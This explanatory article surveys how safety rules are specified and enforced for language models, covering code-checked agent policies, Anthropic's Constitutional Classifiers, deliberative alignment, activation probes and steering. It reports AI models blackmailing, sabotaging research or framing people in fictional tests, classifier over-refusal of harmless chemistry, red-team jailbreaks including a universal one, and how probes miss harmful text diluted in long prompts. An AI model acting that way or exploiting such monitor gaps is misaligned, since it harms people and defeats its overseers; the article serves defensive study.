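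| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, GPT-5, users seeking violations | 62% | – | – |

The code guaranteed zero violations, because the researchers counted only breaches of rules that it enforced. The more informative result is that the agents didn't complete fewer tasks. When the code rejected an action, it returned an error message explaining why, and the agent could often find an acceptable way to finish. The increases for the airline assistant were small enough to be due to chance.

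The comparison is with an agent that has the policy in its own prompt. It does not include a separate guard such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which might have caught many of the same violations. A guard would still make some mistakes, while a correct check blocks every call that breaks its rule. Writing a correct check can require specialist knowledge, and the researchers left out ten of the medical rules because they had no expert to specify details such as the right dosage units for each drug.

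### Which rules can't be converted?

Hong and colleagues sort the rules that code couldn't enforce into four groups:

- rules on tone and style, such as a requirement that a medical assistant remain neutral
- bans on invented information, since a program can't generally tell whether a sentence has support
- instructions to follow a procedure in conversation, such as asking for a customer's details before discussing the trip
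- rules that need common sense, such as a ban on offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it

Most content policies pose the same difficulty, because a guard for a forum or chatbot checks free text instead of tool calls. The gardening forum could use code to detect links to known shops, but it would still need a person or a model to decide whether a post recommends a product.

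Developers can sometimes rewrite a rule so that code can enforce it. For the procedure, they could use one agent to collect the customer's details and another to discuss the trip. For compensation, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the payment tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule is precise and easy to check, but it is an allowlist with one word, so the program would reject an explicit request for "something to make up for the delay".

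## What changes when written rules are used to generate the training data?

Developers can use a written policy once, before training, to have a language model write examples of what the rules allow and disallow. They then train a classifier, or the assistant itself, on those examples. The finished system takes less compute to run than a guard model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which is given the policy with every item, but it has learned the rules only through the examples.

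### What can get lost between a rule and a trained system

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to give recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, a pair that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) uses as an illustration. Something can go wrong at each stage:

- *Writing the rules.* The developer might allow recipes and ban chemical weapons but forget safety advice, such as which cleaning products people should never mix. No example will then cover such questions, and the classifier's verdicts on them will depend on what it learned from other subjects.
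- *Generating the examples.* If every generated request about the gas is a direct question in English, the classifier may miss the same request in Spanish.
- *Training.* If the harmful examples are long and technical and the harmless ones are short and chatty, the classifier may learn to flag technical prose. No rule mentions this pattern, but it fits the labels.

Testing the classifier on more examples from the same generator would not reveal any of these errors, because the new examples would have the same gaps and patterns.

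### From paired rules to a score for every token

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used generated examples to build filters that keep Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They call their set of rules a constitution, though it is separate from the one that Anthropic uses to train Claude itself. The method has six steps:

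1. *Write paired classes.* In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful classes cover acquiring, producing and weaponising certain internationally controlled chemicals. The harmless classes include ordinary chemistry, such as the chemistry of baking, and ordinary requests on other subjects. They also include harmful requests on other subjects, such as phishing, because these are outside this classifier's target.
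2. *Generate prompts and responses.* A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests for each class, then harmful and harmless responses to them. A second model removes accidental refusals, which could otherwise end up with the wrong label.
3. *Rewrite for variety.* Models translate and paraphrase the examples and imitate the style of known attacks.
4. *Add harmless data.* Outside contractors supply a pool of ordinary requests and responses.
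5. *Train two classifiers.* One checks the user's prompt and the other checks the response.
6. *Score during output.* After each token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete response will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the response.

Some harmless classes share phrases with harmful ones. "Scaling up production" appears on the harmful list for restricted chemicals and on the harmless list for agriculture, so the agriculture entry is a boundary example written as a rule.

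The last step affects how the output classifier should learn. Once the system has stopped a response, a low score on a later token can't restart it. During training, Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually replaced the score for each token with the highest score so far:

score at token t = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

If the individual scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the running scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the response stops at the second token. In a test with about 10,000 attacks, 1.17% of cases were stopped only after harmful information had appeared.

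### The prototype and the updated version

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and an estimated 183 took an active part. The researchers estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports described a strategy that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and this overblocking may explain much of its resistance.

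For the updated version, the researchers greatly expanded the harmless classes, added training data, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model. In automated tests, 86% of attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The refusal rate on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more compute.

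The fall from 44% to 0.38 points exaggerates the improvement because the updated version covered only chemical weapons. When applied to the prototype's wider target, the new method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Attackers had more success in a public demonstration in February 2025. Anthropic asked the public to get detailed answers to eight questions on chemical weapons from a guarded model, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but by the end of the week four participants had answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

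Sharma and colleagues also compared the updated classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model prompted with a written description of the target. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer harmless conversations and cost less. The comparison slightly favours the trained classifiers, since the prompt contained a few paragraphs instead of the full lists of classes.

Spillover was much higher on questions close to the target. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the school- and college-level chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Claude itself refused 3.6% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to the classifiers' limited grasp of advanced chemistry, and larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes.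 The rules may also have contributed, because their harmless classes cover school, household and industrial chemistry in far more detail than research chemistry.

### Why harmless rules help catch harmful text

To test what the harmless classes contribute, the researchers trained classifiers without the examples generated from them, using only the pool of ordinary text as harmless data. Including the generated examples improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. The researchers set each threshold to keep false positives below a limit, so a classifier that gives harmless chemistry high scores needs a higher threshold and misses more of the target. Leaving out a harmless rule can therefore cause misses as well as spillover.

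Removing any one of the three groups of harmless classes also made the classifiers worse, even when the group was unrelated to chemistry. In early experiments, false positives fell when the researchers added classes for subjects that a previous version had refused too often.

The model's earlier training matters too. Classifiers worked best when the researchers started from a model that had only learned to predict text. Starting from a version of Claude with safety training gave worse results, probably because that training had already taught the model a different standard of harm. It might treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, for example, while these rules concern only chemical weapons. The guards that kept flagging conversations after researchers deleted the broken rule may have done so for a similar reason.

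Adding examples can also make a classifier worse if their labels are unreliable. For the prototype, the researchers had a model invent new attacks and harmless requests as training data. They left these examples out of the updated version because some of the supposedly harmless requests were too close to the harmful classes.

### A second generation that reads both sides

The first classifiers checked prompts and responses separately, so they could miss a response that was harmful only in light of its prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. This took 50% more compute, so they added less compute-intensive screening before it.

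In the final system, a probe first checks the activations that Claude produces while answering. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier trained from a small Claude model, which reads the exchange itself. The system then combines the two unscaled scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms, as in the two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance*. The table compares this system with three earlier designs, including a rebuilt version of the first generation. A serious breach is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

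| System | What it reads | Cost relative to first generation | Traffic refused | Serious breaches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | Prompt and response separately | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | Response with its prompt | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | The same, with a smaller model screening first | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
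| Final system | Activations, then some full exchanges | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that its final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% reduction, comparing a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 version's 0.38 points. Compared with the rebuilt first generation, the reduction is about a third, and two of the intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates.

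The evidence that the final system is more resistant is also limited. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious breach and no universal jailbreak. But at the first generation's rate, that many attempts would have produced only three or four serious breaches, so the difference could be due to chance.

The probe's training also shows how a label can teach something that the rules don't contain. Each generated exchange has one label, although its opening may be harmless even if the rest isn't. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless question and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 0.5, halfway between the labels. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token position a weight in the loss:

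weight at position t ∝ e^(zₜ/τ)

Here zₜ is the probe's smoothed, unscaled score and τ controls how strongly the weights differ. With τ = 1, a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score with little penalty, even when the exchange is labelled harmful. Both this weighting and averaging scores over neighbouring tokens clearly improved detection.

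### Training an assistant to reason over a policy

Developers can use the same approach to train the assistant itself. In *deliberative alignment*, a method that OpenAI researchers introduced, a model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a common version:

1. A capable reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant policy.
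2. It writes out its reasoning and then an answer.
3. Another model, or the same one, trains on the request, the reasoning and the answer, without the policy in the prompt.

The trained model then has to recall the relevant rules by itself.

*STAR-1* (2025) applies this method with eight categories of harm. Each category has a policy with an objective and rules for responding. A language model assigns each request to one or more categories, and the reasoning model receives the corresponding policy. A request for help with an email to steal banking details, for example, went into the category for privacy and personal data. If that policy has no rule on fraud, the resulting training example may teach the student to refuse for an incomplete reason, even if the refusal is correct.

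The quality of the examples also depends on the model that writes them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* found that larger teacher models gave safer responses to the training requests. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) found that reasoning models generally did better than models that answer directly when both had a written specification to follow. This is evidence that reasoning helps models follow rules they are given, but it doesn't show how well a model remembers rules after training.

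### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents describing how their assistants should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model, including a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules from defaults. Users and app developers can change only the defaults. For example, a user who wants to be insulted for fun can override the default against abuse, but users can't override the rule against helping to build a bomb.

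The Spec pairs many principles with sample cases, usually a short request with one acceptable and one unacceptable response. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The acceptable response provides the plan, and the unacceptable one first asks the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI uses only a few cases and chooses ones near difficult boundaries, much like the boundary examples in refusal training.

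Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, released in January 2026, replaced an earlier list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) compares the Model Spec to case law and describes Claude's constitution as more philosophical, since it explains at length what honesty is and why it matters instead of only ordering the model to be honest.

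The contrast is only partial, because the Spec also explains its aims and lists considerations to weigh where no mechanical rule would work, such as how easily someone could reverse an action. Developers can train a model with either document by using it to generate examples, including it in the model's reasoning or grading the model's answers against it.

### Rules, cases and reasons in unforeseen situations

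Suppose a user asks an AI agent to free up space on a shared computer, and the largest folder holds the only copy of a colleague's photographs. A rule against deleting files without permission may not help, because the user has just given permission. An example of an agent asking before it deletes old emails might help, if the agent recognises the similarity. An explanation that people can't undo some mistakes, and that the agent should check before risking one, applies directly to the photographs, and also to a non-refundable hotel booking.

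However, the explanation leaves more to judgement. One agent might ask before deleting any temporary file and another only before deleting photographs, and both could cite the same reason. A rule that requires confirmation before any deletion makes an agent's behaviour easier to predict and test, though it would annoy many users.

OpenAI argues that more intelligent models will still need explicit rules. A capable model can find the right answer to a mathematics problem, but people disagree about what "helpful and safe" means. If those words were the only rule, the model would decide the details and the public would have nothing specific to criticise. Rules also help when a model can't see a user's wider circumstances. OpenAI doesn't expect rules to anticipate every case or capture everything that matters. It expects general skills, such as communicating uncertainty and avoiding unpleasant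 surprises, to matter more as agents gain autonomy.

A model may not follow a rule after training, even if the rule is good. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can't cover every rare situation and partly because a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. OpenAI considers deliberative alignment helpful but incomplete.

### Do explanations work better than demonstrations?

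The most direct evidence comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They then trained it further on different generated datasets:

| Further training | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
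| Similar situations in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with more discussion of ethics in the responses | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger version of that dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In both 30-million-token datasets, the researchers kept only responses in which the model behaved well. The difference between 15% and 3% therefore suggests that the model learned something from the explanation that it didn't learn from the action alone.

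The advice dataset was least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. To create it, the researchers divided Claude's constitution into sections and had Claude write difficult requests based on them. Claude then drafted responses and rewrote each one with the relevant section in its prompt. Without this rewrite, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. The advice dataset also gave the best overall result on a broader test of misaligned behaviour, whereas training on situations similar to the original test had not reduced misalignment on such broader measures.

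These experiments don't fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of other improvements. To get more ethical discussion, the researchers had temporarily instructed the model to be transparent, follow social norms and leave final decisions to people. The rewrite may also have improved the advice itself, not just the explanation. The study also didn't compare the same content written as rules, sample cases and explanations, so it can't show that Anthropic's kind of document works better than OpenAI's.

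The study gives an example of principles illustrated too narrowly. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations without tools, and the researchers think this largely explains its misbehaviour as an agent. When they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the same harmful requests, misalignment fell faster during training, even though the tasks never required the tools.

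Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, found much weaker effects. Researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents from *Alignment Pretraining* in which AIs behave well, and another on documents in which they behave badly. The first model did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. The two scored about the same on most tests of realistic conversation, and their average scores on agent tasks didn't differ significantly.

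OpenAI's documents explained why each AI had avoided the alternative, so including reasons isn't enough by itself. But the documents described invented AIs in a fairly narrow range of situations, while Anthropic's also described the character and values Claude should have. OpenAI's models then received training in reasoning and coding but no safety training, which might have strengthened or weakened the effect. OpenAI lists teaching a model its own specification among the variations still to test.

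## What does steering act on when the target is a direction inside the model?

Steering represents the target as a vector that developers can store, strengthen or switch off, whereas training on generated examples encodes it somewhere in the model's weights. But the vector consists of thousands of unlabelled numbers, and what it represents depends on the examples used to compute it.

### From two sets of examples to a direction

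A common way to find a steering vector is the *difference of means*. Developers run two sets of texts through the model, record the activations at one layer and subtract one average from the other:

v = average of h over target examples − average of h over contrast examples

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (5, 3) and (7, 5), with an average of (6, 4). Two harmless requests give (1, 0) and (3, 2), with an average of (2, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the vector v, which is (4, 3).

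Suppose the first number rises with the harm in a request and the second with how much the request sounds like a command. If the harmful requests were mostly commands and the harmless ones mostly questions, as Tasawong and colleagues found in WildGuardMix, part of v represents phrasing. The subtraction cancels only what the two sets share, so any other difference, such as length, subject or language, also enters v. If the harmless examples had also been commands, with an average of (2, 4), v would have been (4, 0). Matched examples therefore serve the same purpose here as boundary examples in refusal training.

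### Reading a direction and writing to it

Developers can use a direction in two ways. A probe reads it, by measuring how far an activation lies along v:

score = (v · h) ÷ length of v

With v = (4, 3), the average harmful request scores 7.2 and the average harmless one 2.2, so a natural threshold is halfway between, at 4.7. At that threshold, the probe flags a strongly worded but harmless command at (2, 6), which scores 5.2, and misses a harmful question at (5, 0), which scores 4.0. With the matched vector (4, 0), the score is the first coordinate, and a threshold of 4 classifies both correctly.

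Steering adds the direction v to the model's activation. If v is (4, 3) and the average activation for harmless requests is (2, 1), adding v gives (6, 4), the average for harmful requests. A model trained to refuse harmful requests is then likely to refuse.

A direction that helps a probe detect something may have no effect when used for steering. Suppose only the first number affects whether the model's later layers produce a refusal. The second number still helps a probe whenever harmful requests tend to be commands, but raising it would not cause refusals. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could detect hallucinations, or invented claims, but steering failed to correct them in all seven models tested. In every model above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations at least as well as the probes did. The probes' remaining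 advantage was that they could flag a likely hallucination before the model wrote anything.

### Probes in production

Reading a model's activations with a probe takes little extra compute because the model computes them anyway, and developers now use probes in widely available products. Anthropic's newer classifiers include one, and Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

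A probe that averages its scores across all tokens can miss harmful text in a long document. Suppose a prompt counts as harmful if its average score is above zero. A prompt with 20 harmful tokens scoring 5 and 20 harmless ones scoring −1 averages 2, so the probe catches it. If someone pastes the same text into a document with 9,960 more harmless tokens, each also scoring −1, the average falls to about −0.99 and the probe misses it.

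Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, since the maximum is 5 in both cases. But a single harmless token with a high score then causes a false alarm, and long texts are more likely to contain one. A compromise is to average the scores within every stretch of ten tokens and take the highest average. A stretch with one token scoring 5 and nine scoring −1 then averages −0.4 and raises no alarm, while the harmful passage still scores 5. Kramár and colleagues tried several designs along these lines, including one that takes the maximum and another that combines short stretches with learned weights. Training on long prompts instead gave similar results but raised training costs more than tenfold.

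Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted to do the same task, at less than 1/10,000 of the cost. As in Anthropic's system, a language model can check some of the probe's decisions, in this case those with scores between two thresholds. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. The error rate gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless requests unrelated to cyberattacks.

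Besides a better design, probes needed varied training data to handle unfamiliar inputs. Kramár and colleagues report that multi-turn conversations and known methods of evading safeguards remain difficult. Their techniques did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

A short written instruction can help a probe classify unfamiliar material. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) added an instruction to each request, telling the model to classify the request, and then applied a probe to the resulting activations. It tested every probe on benchmarks the probe had not seen in training. Asking for a classification made the probes better at ranking malicious inputs above harmless ones, even when the instruction gave no meaningful criterion. Naming the actual criterion mainly improved precision at the low false-positive rates that a filter for ordinary traffic needs. All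 the tests used single chat messages, so they don't show whether the benefit extends to long conversations or an agent's tool calls.

Developers may rely more on probes as models write down less of their reasoning. In Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team gives this as one reason for its shift towards near-term safety uses, including monitoring activations. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

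### Deciding when to steer

Conditional steering has two targets to specify, when to act and what to change. If the condition is poor, steering misses harmful requests or interferes with harmless ones. Even when the condition is right, a poor vector changes the wrong thing.

Lee and colleagues, whose method is called CAST, check the prompt once and then decide whether to add a refusal vector. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, published in October 2026, make the decision again at each token of the reply. They also replace the single refusal vector with many smaller directions:

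1. They train a codebook of 800 vectors, each standing for a recurring pattern in the model's activations. At every token, the software finds the entry closest to the current activation.
2. They estimate how strongly each entry is associated with harm. If N training responses contain the entry, H of them are harmful, and r is the share of harmful responses overall, the estimate is p = (H + 10r) ÷ (N + 10). An entry counts as harmful if p is above r.
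3. For each harmful entry, they find the benign entry with the nearest average activation. The steering direction is the benign average minus the harmful one, which is again a difference of means.
4. When a token matches a harmful entry, they turn its activation part of the way towards that direction without changing its length. The more strongly the entry is associated with harm, the larger the turn. They leave tokens that match benign entries unchanged.

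An entry can count as harmful even when most of the responses containing it are safe. In one of the training sets, about a third of responses were harmful. If 20 of those responses contained an entry and eight were harmful, p would be 0.38, and the entry would count as harmful although the other 12 responses were safe. This would still result in an edit, though a very small one.

The researchers compared TRACE with three alternatives on prompts from WildGuard's data. One alternative just includes a reminder in the prompt to respond responsibly. In each pair below, the first figure is the share of replies judged harmful on prompts that originally produced a harmful reply. The second is the share of refusals on prompts that originally produced a safe reply.

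| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 87% / 25% | 85% / 31% | 84% / 23% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 29% / 33% | 59% / 36% | 56% / 24% |
| Refusal vector always added | 0% / 97% | 0% / 93% | 0% / 100% |
| CAST | 28% / 49% | 71% / 43% | 30% / 47% |
| TRACE | 31% / 25% | 59% / 31% | 44% / 23% |

Always adding the refusal vector stopped every harmful reply, but it also turned almost every safe reply into a refusal. CAST turned fewer safe replies into refusals, but it still raised refusals by 12 to 24 percentage points. TRACE raised them by less than one point, though it left many harmful replies that constant steering stopped. On Llama, the reminder stopped as many harmful replies as TRACE.

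TRACE did better on a second dataset, S-Eval, where it reduced harmful replies to between 6% and 25% and changed refusals by at most 1.2 points. CAST left more harmful replies on S-Eval and refused more.

The refusal figures need careful interpretation. The original safe replies already included refusals, so some of these prompts were probably harmful and deserved one. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which would not detect other damage to a reply. In a separate run on Qwen, TRACE edited 1,081 of 1,441 safe responses at least once, changing about 11% of tokens in safe responses and about 63% in harmful ones. Three of the six combinations of model and dataset failed to meet one of the researchers' limits on text quality, so some harmful replies may have disappeared because the text got worse.

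### Half of the entries have no name

TRACE records every entry it matches, so a developer could in principle look up why it changed a reply. To make the records readable, Garg and colleagues had Gemini describe the entries in the codebook for Qwen. Gemini described each of the 796 entries that were common enough three times, each time from a separate sample of 25 excerpts. They kept a name only if at least two of the three descriptions agreed.

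This method produced names for 422 entries, or 53%. Another 250 didn't get two clear descriptions, and for 124 the descriptions didn't agree. The unnamed entries may still stand for something that a better method could identify, but for now the meaning of nearly half the target's entries is unknown.

The gaps in naming are largest where an auditor would most want an explanation. In harmful responses that the detector caught, an average of 76% of the recorded sequence up to detection had no agreed name, compared with 42% in safe responses that it correctly passed. Each steering edit moves from a harmful entry to a benign one, and both entries had names in only 7.9% of edits.

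Some of the named edits are easy to understand. The most frequent one with agreed labels moved activations from "Instructional guides for cyberattacks and data exploitation" towards "Information request refusal". But only 79 of the 283 harmful responses that TRACE edited contained any edit from an entry that Gemini had labelled harmful to one it had labelled benign. The steering also doesn't use the names. They summarise the text before a token and don't prove that its content caused the edit. An auditor can use them to find cases worth examining, but can't approve the target by reading its list of names.

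### Safety features tied to a language

Steering along a direction can also have side effects because of how the model arranges its concepts. Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied this in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (August 2026) using sparse autoencoders, which Rathi and Radford had used to label tokens. Developers can also steer a model by strengthening or suppressing individual features.

For each of eight languages, the researchers found the five features that best indicated that a model was about to give a harmful answer. They used the same method to find the features that best indicated the language of the prompt. They then measured how similar the two sets of directions were, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

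In one test, they suppressed the five harm features in Llama during the first 100 tokens of each reply. They had chosen these features using one dataset and tested them on another:

| Language | Similarity of harm and language features | Harmful replies | Fall in lines written in the right language | Fully fluent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.18 | 12.2% → 5.1% | 4 points | 93% |
| Arabic | 0.33 | 20.9% → 13.6% | 11 points | 88% |
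| Chinese | 0.41 | 28.5% → 21.7% | 23 points | 80% |
| Vietnamese | 0.47 | 26.5% → 19.6% | 20 points | 80% |

Harmful replies fell by about seven points in every language, but the side effects were much larger where the harm and language features were similar. In Hindi, suppressing harm features reduced harmful replies from 27% to 8% in Llama and from 51% to 20% in Qwen, but only 76% and 79% of the replies were fully fluent. In Gemma, where the two kinds of feature were almost unrelated, 95% were fluent, but harmful replies fell only from 10.9% to 7.5%.

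Some of the apparent gain in safety may come from the loss of fluency, because the researchers told the models judging the replies to count incoherent ones as safe.

An experiment on Qwen gives the clearest evidence that the overlap causes the loss of language. The researchers replaced safety features for Vietnamese with Chinese ones. Harmful replies fell from 19.6% to 15.6%, but the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. They then repeated the swap with features chosen to be nearly unrelated to either language. The share of Vietnamese fell by only about one point, and harmful replies fell to 17.2%, a reduction about two fifths smaller than in the first swap.

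Better-matched examples would not have prevented this, because the researchers had selected the harm features one language at a time, using harmful and harmless examples in the same language. The overlap was in the model, and developers can find it only by measuring what else changes when they steer.

### Choosing features by their descriptions

A developer could also specify a target without collecting examples, by searching the written descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features for "virology" and suppressing the features that match.

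Early results for unlearning were mixed. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tested features related to biology in small Gemma models. Suppressing single features made the models fail some of the WMDP biology questions, with few side effects in other subjects. Suppressing many features at once covered more topics but caused at least as much unwanted damage as RMU.

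In 2025, *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared features with simpler methods and reported that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". A difference of means was strong at detecting concepts, but it is not strong for every target. When Garg and colleagues adapted it to detect harmful responses from Qwen in the WildGuard data, it wrongly flagged 25.5% of safe ones, compared with 4.5% for TRACE's own detector.

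Recent work applies the same idea to a model's neurons, which can be found without a second network. A neuron responds to certain inputs by adding a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how strongly it responds, so it resembles a small conditional steering vector that the model has learned by itself. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without needing labeled examples of the target, using the neurons' descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their effect on the output.

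These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. So descriptions can replace labelled data with some loss of accuracy, which may be worthwhile for a new kind of harm with few examples.

A description can still be misleading. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a companion piece by the same researchers, describes a Llama neuron that adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, when the subject is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of one of the Gospels. The neuron's automated description covers what activates it but doesn't mention "John". A developer who suppressed the neuron to remove knowledge of hacking tools might also affect answers about the Bible.

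### Does one unit stand for one concept?

Choosing targets inside a model would be much easier if each unit had a single meaning. For years, most researchers assumed that individual neurons don't, because many respond to unrelated inputs. The standard explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent several concepts. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely to separate these concepts.

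Several groups challenged that view in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is considered a single job.

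In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire gave more detailed evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in a model with 35 billion parameters, excluding one part of the network, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, when the alternatives were random text. Similarly, in Anthropic's work that month, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

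Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are exceptions and have several unrelated roles. The number of roles a neuron appears to have can also depend on whether we look at its inputs or its output. The "John" neuron responds to two unrelated subjects, but it adds the same name each time. Random text is also an easy comparison for a safety target. A description that separates passages on cyberattacks from passages on cookery may fail to separate them from advice on defending a network.

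*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the LessWrong user inneratom-ai (2026), questions how well the result holds as models grow. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss within 2.9% of normal. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore be proportionally sparser but still give developers far more neurons to check.

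Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, and two vectors that each steer for one task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third task. These results count against many researchers' assumption that a direction stands for a concept and its strength for the concept's intensity. If a vector can behave like this, its strength is part of the target specification, and a developer who tests it at one strength can't assume that a higher one will produce more of the same behaviour.

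One objection is that Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave strangely, whereas a difference of means comes from the model's ordinary activations. Hewitt sees no reason to call averages more natural, and points out that vectors trained directly for a task usually steer better. The experiments show that this behaviour is possible in common models, but not how often it occurs with vectors that developers use. They don't contradict the findings on neurons, since a direction can combine the effects of many neurons that each have one function.

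## How can anyone tell what a target specification leaves out?

Nobody can tell what a steering vector will affect by looking at its numbers, and reading a blocklist or policy doesn't show everything it leaves out, so developers have to search for misses. Misses are much harder to count than spillover because they are among the documents a filter didn't flag, which nobody had a reason to read. When a filter blocks something harmless, the user may complain, and developers can read a sample of what it flagged. Reading 3,000 flagged documents would let them estimate the filter's precision to within about two percentage points.

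### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a filter passes a billion documents as harmless. Developers read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find none that belong to the target. If a share m of the passed documents are misses, the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − m)^3000

This chance is 5% when m is about 0.1%, so the developers can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the passed documents are misses. For any sample of n documents with no misses, the 95% limit is roughly 3 ÷ n.

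A limit of 0.1% still allows a million misses in a billion documents. The filter's minimum recall depends on how many target documents it caught. If it caught nine million, its recall is at least 90%, but if it caught only 100,000, its recall could be as low as 9%. Lowering the limit to 1,000 misses would take a sample of three million documents in which readers found no targets. These figures hold only if the readers recognise every target document. If they overlook half, the limit doubles.

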